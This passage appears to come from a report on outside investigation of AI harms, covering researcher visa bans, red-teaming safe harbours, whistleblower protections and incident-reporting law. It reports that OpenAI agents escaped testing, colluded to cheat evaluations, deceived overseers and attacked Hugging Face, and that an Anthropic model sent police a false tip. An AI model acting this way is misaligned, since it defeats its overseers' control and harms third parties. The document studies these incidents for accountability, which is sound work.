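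Boasberg accepted that the government could act against foreign officials who use state power to suppress speech in the United States. He treated Breton as a closer case than the others because Breton had warned X about European penalties while in office. But he found that the government had not tied any of the four nonprofit leaders to the use of foreign state power. He also relied on a State Department cable that told visa officers to look for fact-checking and content moderation in applicants' work histories, criteria that describe a job rather than an act of censorship.

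The government's argument is strongest for HateAid, which has official "trusted flagger" status under the EU's Digital Services Act, so platforms must give its reports priority. However, a trusted flagger can't order a platform to remove anything.

The coalition told the court that some foreign members had narrowed their research, stopped speaking in public or planned to leave the country, and that it had suspended its in-person events in the United States. These are the plaintiff's accounts, but the government did not seriously contest that such self-censorship is an injury. Boasberg refused a separate request to bar officials from using information filed in the case for immigration enforcement, finding no concrete threat once he had suspended the policy. A researcher who gives evidence in such a lawsuit therefore still takes some risk.

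Ahmed's position remains insecure despite the July ruling. He is a permanent resident living in Washington, and Rubio declared him deportable on December 19, 2025. Boasberg expressly decided nothing about any individual's removal. On September 8, 2026, Loretta Preska, a federal judge in New York, dismissed Ahmed's own lawsuit because a recent appeal ruling left her without jurisdiction. Singh and Raymond (2026), in *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him*, reported that she thought he "very well may have valid causes of action" and kept an order against his detention in force for five more business days. CCDH then asked her to extend it. In the coalition's case, the Knight Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* lists a motion to clarify Boasberg's order as pending.

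Rubio's decision came before CCDH's study of Grok, so the study cannot have caused it. The government cited CCDH's earlier reports and its campaigns to pressure advertisers. CCDH campaigns against the platforms it studies, which is a good reason to check its methods carefully but does not make its findings false.

### A safe harbour for testers

Testing a chatbot for dangerous replies usually breaks its terms of service, because the terms forbid asking for such replies. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and co-authors, proposes that companies promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow the rules for disclosing what they find. Companies would also promise not to suspend these researchers' accounts for the testing, with universities or other trusted outsiders helping to decide who qualifies, or independent reviewers hearing appeals.

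The second promise would have helped the Ad Observatory if Facebook had made it. Software companies have offered similar protection to people who look for security flaws, and since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. But a tester who shows that a chatbot encourages self-harm may not count as a security researcher.

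Companies reasonably worry that criminals can also claim to be doing research, and that a dangerous reply is just as dangerous in a tester's account. Outside vetting addresses much of this, but it slows the work and may exclude newsrooms and amateurs. A voluntary promise also leaves the company some control over what "good faith" means. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety testers from the law against bypassing digital locks, partly because the obstacles they described came mainly from companies' terms and account suspensions. A safe harbour written into law would be more dependable than a voluntary promise, but it would not give testers a right to the company's logs or protect them from a visa ban.

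### What protects an employee who talks

Since January 2026, SB 53 has protected AI company employees in California whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger, or a breach of the law, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

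California's SB 53 would not protect a product manager who tells a newspaper that executives ignored a warning about one violent user. The manager's job may not be one the law covers, the danger falls far below its threshold, and a newspaper is not a protected recipient. California's general whistleblower law is wider, but it too mainly protects reports to authorities and supervisors. A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 was written to include contractors, whom SB 53 leaves out.

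European law offers more protection to people who approach a non-state group. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, and it covers contractors and former staff as well as employees. It can protect someone who goes public, but usually only if that person first reported to an authority and got no adequate response in time. The source can skip that step if the public is in imminent danger or the authority is likely to conceal evidence. The source must also have had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true. The information must concern a breach of the law, and much harmful conduct by a chatbot may not break any law.

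A group should therefore ask potential sources to see an employment lawyer before they hand anything over. US trade secrets law gives people immunity for disclosing a secret in confidence to a lawyer or a government official in order to report a suspected breach of the law. The immunity doesn't cover disclosure to a journalist or a tribunal.

### Intimate conversations and the dead

Publishing an intimate conversation can hurt the user and the people it mentions. European data protection law requires countries to make exceptions for journalism, and the EU's highest court has interpreted journalism broadly enough to cover work by people who are not professional reporters. A careful group may therefore be able to publish such a conversation lawfully, but it still has to decide whether it should, given the possible harm.

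The best test for keeping a passage is whether a finding depends on it. A report on what a chatbot said about suicide may need to include the exchange just before, but probably not the user's complaints about a sister. An outsider should confirm that the cuts don't change the meaning. The group should also avoid pasting the conversation into a commercial chatbot for analysis, because that would send it to another company, or even back to the accused one. It can run a model on its own computer instead.

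The dead cannot consent, and data protection and defamation law generally do not cover them. Relatives are the obvious people to ask, but they may disagree or have interests of their own. After Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, her estate wanted his chats, which might show why she died. Relatives' wishes should count heavily in decisions about private details, but relatives should not be able to block or demand a finding about the system.

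Some evidence is too dangerous to publish. The World Health Organization advises journalists not to describe methods of suicide, because doing so can lead to more deaths, but a chatbot's reply may include a method. In that case, the group can report that the reply contained specific instructions, publish the hash of the full text and have a clinician confirm the description. Judge Corley similarly kept the exchanges about weapons and explosives out of the Tumbler Ridge release.

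Before a family hands over any chats, investigators should also warn them that a court case may follow publication and could expose much more than the conversations. In the lawsuit over Adam Raine's death, OpenAI asked for a list of people who had attended his memorial, the Financial Times reported in October 2025. The family's lawyers called the request harassment, though people who knew him could have relevant evidence about his life.

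## Carrying findings into law and policy

A non-state group can't make anyone act on its findings, so its effect on policy depends on people with more power. A finding can have four degrees of effect: an authority cites it, an authority opens its own inquiry, the company changes its conduct, or a court, legislature or regulator changes a rule. These don't always happen in that order. For example, Meta removed passages from its chatbot rules when a Reuters reporter asked about them, before any senator had read the story.

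A policy can follow a report without resulting from it. Legislators may have drafted the policy before the report came out, or several scandals may have broken at the same time, so each degree of influence needs its own test.

| Degree | What would show the link | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| An authority cites the finding | The authority's document names the finding and describes it correctly | Treating a mention as agreement |
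| An authority opens an inquiry | The inquiry began after publication, and the authority gave the finding as a reason | Overlooking an earlier complaint |
| The company changes its conduct | Outsiders can date and check the change, and the company had not already planned it | Accepting an announcement as proof |
| A rule changes | The drafters credit the finding, or the rule contains something that came from it | Ignoring a bill that predates the report |

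Dates can only rule out a link between an investigation and an official document. The best evidence for a link is usually a detail in the document that must have come from the investigation.

### Meta's chatbots and Grok's images

Reuters published its story about Meta's internal standards on August 14, 2025. The next day Senator Josh Hawley, the Republican chair of a Judiciary subcommittee, opened an inquiry and demanded every version of the "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The public knew that title only from Reuters, so his inquiry clearly drew on its story. On August 25, 44 state attorneys general used the same revelations in a letter to Meta and other AI companies.

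The Reuters story is less clearly connected to the action taken by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). On September 11, the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they tested the effects of companion chatbots on children. It might well have done so without the story, because Adam Raine's parents had sued OpenAI in late August and other families had been suing Character.AI, another chatbot company, since 2024.

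In October 2025 California enacted SB 243, which requires safeguards for minors who use companion chatbots. The bill's sponsor had introduced it in January, so the Reuters story cannot have prompted the bill, though the story may have won it some votes. Meta had announced in late August that it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers. Someone would have to compare results from the same tests run before and after the announcement to show that Meta's conduct changed.

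The most quoted count of Grok's sexualised images was published too late to have prompted the main official inquiries. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened its investigation of X on January 12, 2026, ten days before the Center for Countering Digital Hate published its estimate of three million images. The European Commission opened formal proceedings on January 26, four days after the estimate, but it had already ordered X on January 8 to keep its documents about Grok. The estimate may have made the cases more urgent.

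There is better evidence that Bouchaud's smaller count contributed to an official investigation. When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating xAI on January 14, he repeated the finding in his announcement that more than half of 20,000 images showed people in minimal clothing. He also relied on news reports about users altering pictures of women and children, so the count was one of several reasons for the investigation.

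A new British offence of creating intimate images without consent also came into force in February 2026. Parliament had passed it in June 2025, six months before the surge in Grok's images. The scandal probably affected the timing, but Parliament had already decided what the offence would prohibit.

### Rotterdam and COMPAS

Lighthouse Reports' investigation of Rotterdam's welfare fraud model was excellent but had little direct effect on the system. The city had already suspended the model in 2021, two years before Lighthouse published, after criticism from its own audit office. Amsterdam stopped its pilot in November 2023 because its own results were poor, before the reporters published their account. Both cities did let outsiders examine their models, which is some change in conduct, though Rotterdam did so under legal pressure.

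ProPublica's work on COMPAS had a quicker effect. In July 2016, seven weeks after publication, the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided the case of Eric Loomis, who had objected to a judge's use of a COMPAS score at his sentencing. The court cited ProPublica's analysis and noted that Northpointe disputed it. It required any sentencing report with a COMPAS score to carry written warnings, including one that studies had raised questions about how COMPAS treats minority offenders.

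This meets the test for a rule change, though the change was small. The court upheld Loomis's sentence and let judges keep using the scores. It did not have to decide whether ProPublica or Northpointe was right, because a warning that studies have "raised questions" is accurate either way. A ban would have required the court to settle much more of the dispute.

James Vacca, the council member behind a 2017 New York City bill on the city's automated decisions, said ProPublica's investigation had inspired it. The resulting law created a task force to recommend how the city should handle such systems. Some members later complained that the city would not give them enough information about the systems it used, so the task force faced the same lack of access as the reporters.

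### The tribunals

The Uyghur Tribunal announced its genocide finding on December 9, 2021. The US government had made its own genocide determination in January, and Britain's House of Commons had passed a motion saying the same in April. The US House of Representatives passed a ban on most imports from Xinjiang the day before the judgment, and the ban became law two weeks after it. The fact that the law followed the judgment therefore doesn't show that the tribunal brought it about.

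The House of Commons debated the judgment in January 2022, and the British government repeated its long-standing policy that only a competent court should decide whether genocide has occurred. Geoffrey Nice's panel had required proof beyond reasonable doubt so that others could rely on its findings, but no standard of proof could have met the government's objection, which concerned the panel's legal status.

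The UN human rights office (OHCHR) published an assessment of Xinjiang in August 2022. It drew on its own interviews with 40 people, official documents and other material, and concluded that China may have committed crimes against humanity. The assessment lends some support to the tribunal's findings about detention and torture, but it did not find genocide, which was the tribunal's most contested conclusion.

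The Russell Tribunal had even less direct effect. Apart from the limited American admission about cluster bombs, there is little sign that it changed how the war was fought, and the war continued for years. It mostly influenced other activists, who borrowed its format for the Permanent Peoples' Tribunal, a tribunal on the Iraq war that finished in Istanbul in 2005, and a later Russell Tribunal on Palestine. None of the four degrees covers this kind of influence, because it changed how civil society groups work rather than official policy.

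### Did California rely on METR?

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. The *Complaint*, published by Attorney General Bonta's office, accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The state wants the surrender of profits, civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and a court order that would change OpenAI's practices.

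The complaint appears to use METR's figures, but its central accusations come from other sources. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the complaint counts around 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 that attacked Hugging Face. These numbers match those of METR's team, Wijk and colleagues. Bonta's lawyers could also have taken them from OpenAI's technical report, which came out on the same day, according to SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. The complaint's figure of 17,600 attacker actions matches Hugging Face's timeline.

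The opening paragraphs set out the main accusations without mentioning METR. They cite OpenAI's admission to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. They also allege that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escaped agents in the weeks before the attack. METR could not have established whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, because its agreement with the company excluded that question. In *Vinyas's Shortform*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, Vinyas (2026) writes that the case rests partly on the attorney general's own investigation.

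That investigation opened in September (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*), after METR's report of August 26. But other states had already begun official inquiries without METR. On August 3, fifteen attorneys general sent OpenAI a letter telling it to preserve eleven categories of material (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They relied on news stories and the two companies' own disclosures. In its August subpoena, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) defined the incident by reference to OpenAI's blog post and Hugging Face's report.

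The August 3 letter also shows the risk of acting on early accounts. The attorneys general wrote that the intrusion "was intended to steal an answer key". METR's transcripts later suggested that most of the agents, though not all, mainly sought information about how the test was scored. The mistake did little harm because OpenAI needed to preserve the same records regardless of the agents' goal, but it would matter more in a claim that depended on motive.

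Eight other states sued OpenAI on October 14, mostly over harm to ChatGPT's users. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that these suits cite OpenAI's own admissions about the Hugging Face attack. A company's admission helps the lawyers suing it because the company can hardly call it biased. In November, four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies under the same California law on unfair competition. The opening of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites newspaper and broadcast reports of several other incidents, including a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police.

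OpenAI has used METR's work in its own defence. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that a company spokesman said OpenAI had made a transparent effort to address the problem, including by publishing independent reports. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a statement that describes METR's work as a report OpenAI "commissioned". The investigators took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models.

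A company that cooperates with outsiders it has chosen is not committed to cooperating with anyone else. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If Bonta is right, METR's three investigators saw evidence in six days, by invitation, that a state with subpoena power could not get in about six weeks.

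### What followed for outside evaluation

METR's investigation had one immediate effect inside OpenAI, whose *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the assessment "informed its own analysis". OpenAI has since announced a framework for identifying and disclosing cases in which its models act against instructions, and Anthropic has admitted six METR evaluators to its offices. Both steps are useful, but neither gives outsiders a right to investigate the next incident.

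Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, argued for such a right in a September 9 letter to OpenAI (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). He cited METR's report and questioned the terms on which METR had worked, asking whether OpenAI had refused METR any information and why the company had supplied data from only a limited period. He also asked about nearly 20,000 posts that other researchers had found on an abandoned German website. OpenAI's agents had apparently left them there over several weeks. METR's main evidence covered a different message board and began on July 7.

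Blumenthal concluded that the law should require independent audits. METR's report gave him a new argument for the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require them and which he and Hawley had introduced in September 2025, ten months before the attack. Some states want courts to impose outside checks sooner. According to Vinyas, the remedies they seek range from disclosure of incidents to a halt on new models until third parties have verified the safeguards.

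### From a volunteer database to international standards

In February 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents. Its 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, include when the event happened, who was harmed and how severely. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, says that the OECD built the framework on earlier work to which his organisation contributed. He says the framework then led to work on incident standards at ETSI, a European standards body, and ISO, an international one.

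The first claim has good support apart from McGregor's word. The OECD lists four sources it used to choose the criteria: the database and the OECD's own news monitor, AI classification system and product recall portal. McGregor is the main source for the second claim, and he has a stake in it. He also belongs to the OECD's network of AI experts and has written for the OECD on incident reporting, so some of the influence may have come from him personally rather than from the records.

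The framework is voluntary, so it can make reports easier to compare but can't require companies to file them. Its influence will depend on whether governments copy its criteria into laws that make reporting mandatory.

### Incident reporting laws

California's SB 53 covers four kinds of critical safety incident at companies that develop the most powerful models:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
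2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to produce such behaviour.

A developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office, which gives non-state groups an official place to send their findings.

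The Hugging Face attack does not fit this list well. It injured nobody, so the third category does not apply. The agents deceived their overseers, but they did so during a hacking test, and lawyers could argue at length about whether the test was designed to produce that behaviour and whether catastrophic risk had increased. According to Vinyas, California's lawsuit rests on older laws about unfair competition and public nuisance.

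SB 53's other main requirement, that large developers publish a safety framework and follow it, may be more useful to outsiders. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without extra precautions that its own framework required. OpenAI maintained that those precautions applied only to models with greater autonomy. The group replied that OpenAI could not show the model lacked that autonomy, according to Fortune (2026), which noted that violations could lead to millions of dollars in penalties. A group can make this kind of case by comparing published documents, without any logs, but it is harder to prove how autonomous the model actually is.

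The EU AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly. The definition covers a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A wrongful refusal of welfare benefits could therefore count, though it would not under SB 53. Providers of high-risk systems must usually report within 15 days of learning of the incident, within ten if someone has died, and within two for the most widespread or disruptive cases. The postponement of the high-risk rules to December 2027 delays most of these reports.

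Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Under a voluntary code of practice, the suggested deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days. It is unclear how far these rules would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, because about 95% of the agents in that attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had never put on the market.

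The United States has no general federal duty of this kind. According to McGregor, H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in mid-June 2026, tries first to define terms such as vulnerability, hazard, accident and misuse, and to create a path to federal incident reporting that begins with voluntary measures. Without such definitions, one database can count a forecast of job losses while another excludes it. If the bill does not pass both chambers before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse, and a sponsor will have to reintroduce it.

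### The case for a state investigation agency

Under a reporting law, an authority learns that an incident happened, but someone still has to find out why. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes an independent agency that would investigate the root causes of significant AI incidents and recommend safety measures. The agency would be part of a wider federal system in which companies must report some incidents, companies and professionals can report others voluntarily, and the public and journalists can report whatever they find. Dixon and Frase argue that each route has gaps if used alone. In healthcare, for example, relying on voluntary reports left incidents unrecorded and produced data that researchers could not compare.

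The Hugging Face case strengthens the argument for an agency with legal powers. Such an agency could have investigated whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate without OpenAI's agreement or another invitation. It could also have read trade secrets and private conversations without publishing them.

McGregor objects on political grounds. Governments have long collected data on security flaws, and most companies accept that this helps everyone. But data about harm can increase a company's liability, so powerful companies will fight its collection, as they have fought the American regulator of consumer products. He recommends that governments begin with AI security incidents and broaden later. A law limited to security incidents would probably be easier to pass, and it would cover agents that break into other companies, but it would leave out the deaths of Adam Raine and Thongbue Wongbandue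 and the welfare recipients whom Rotterdam's model flagged.

American aviation law is a partial model for handling liability. Claimants in a damages case cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence, though they can gather the underlying facts in other ways. A similar rule for AI could make companies more candid, but it could also make it harder for bereaved families to prove their claims if they lack the money to repeat the investigation.

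An agency might also depend heavily on the companies it investigated. The transportation board lets manufacturers take part in the fact-finding because their engineers know the aircraft best, and few people outside the leading AI companies understand those companies' newest models. The agency Dixon and Frase propose would also overlap with existing regulators, since road safety officials already handle crashes involving driver-assistance software.

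Official status would not guarantee that an AI agency survived. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, which the government set up in 2022 to study major hacks, published a severe report on Microsoft in 2024 although it had no subpoena power. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed all its members in January 2025, while they were examining Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. An AI agency would need a statute that protects its members. It would also need a quick way to enforce its demands in court, since California's dispute with OpenAI suggests that subpoena power alone is not enough.

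### Why authorities redo the fact-finding

Even when an authority accepts that an outside report is probably right, it usually gathers the evidence again, partly for legal reasons. A published report is a statement made outside court, and a judge may refuse to treat it as proof unless the people behind it testify and face questions. Reporters often cannot name their sources, and a tribunal's witnesses may never have been cross-examined. An authority that can fine a company must also show the company the evidence and let it respond, even if the reporters already gave it a chance to reply.

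The authority may also need to answer a different question from the one the fact-finders studied. The counts of Grok's images show that X published a great deal of sexualised material, but under the Digital Services Act the Commission has to determine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks before and after it released the feature. The evidence for that is mostly in X's internal documents, and a sample of public images can't replace them.

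Repeating the work can also strengthen the original finding. Two days after the Pegasus Project's first stories in July 2021, Paris prosecutors opened an investigation. France's national cybersecurity agency then examined the phones of three journalists and found traces of Pegasus, as Amnesty's laboratory and its partners had reported. This supported the finding better than another newspaper's endorsement would have, because government specialists had examined the phones. That November the US Commerce Department restricted American exports to NSO, citing evidence that foreign governments had used its spyware against journalists and activists. The department's announcement did not make clear how much of that evidence came from the project.

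The disadvantage is delay, because logs expire and companies replace their models in the meantime. A non-state group can shorten the delay by keeping its evidence ready to hand over and asking witnesses early whether an authority may contact them. It can also ask an authority to send a preservation demand before the group has finished its own work. The fifteen attorneys general sent their demand two weeks after OpenAI admitted its role, when they were still mistaken about the agents' main motive.
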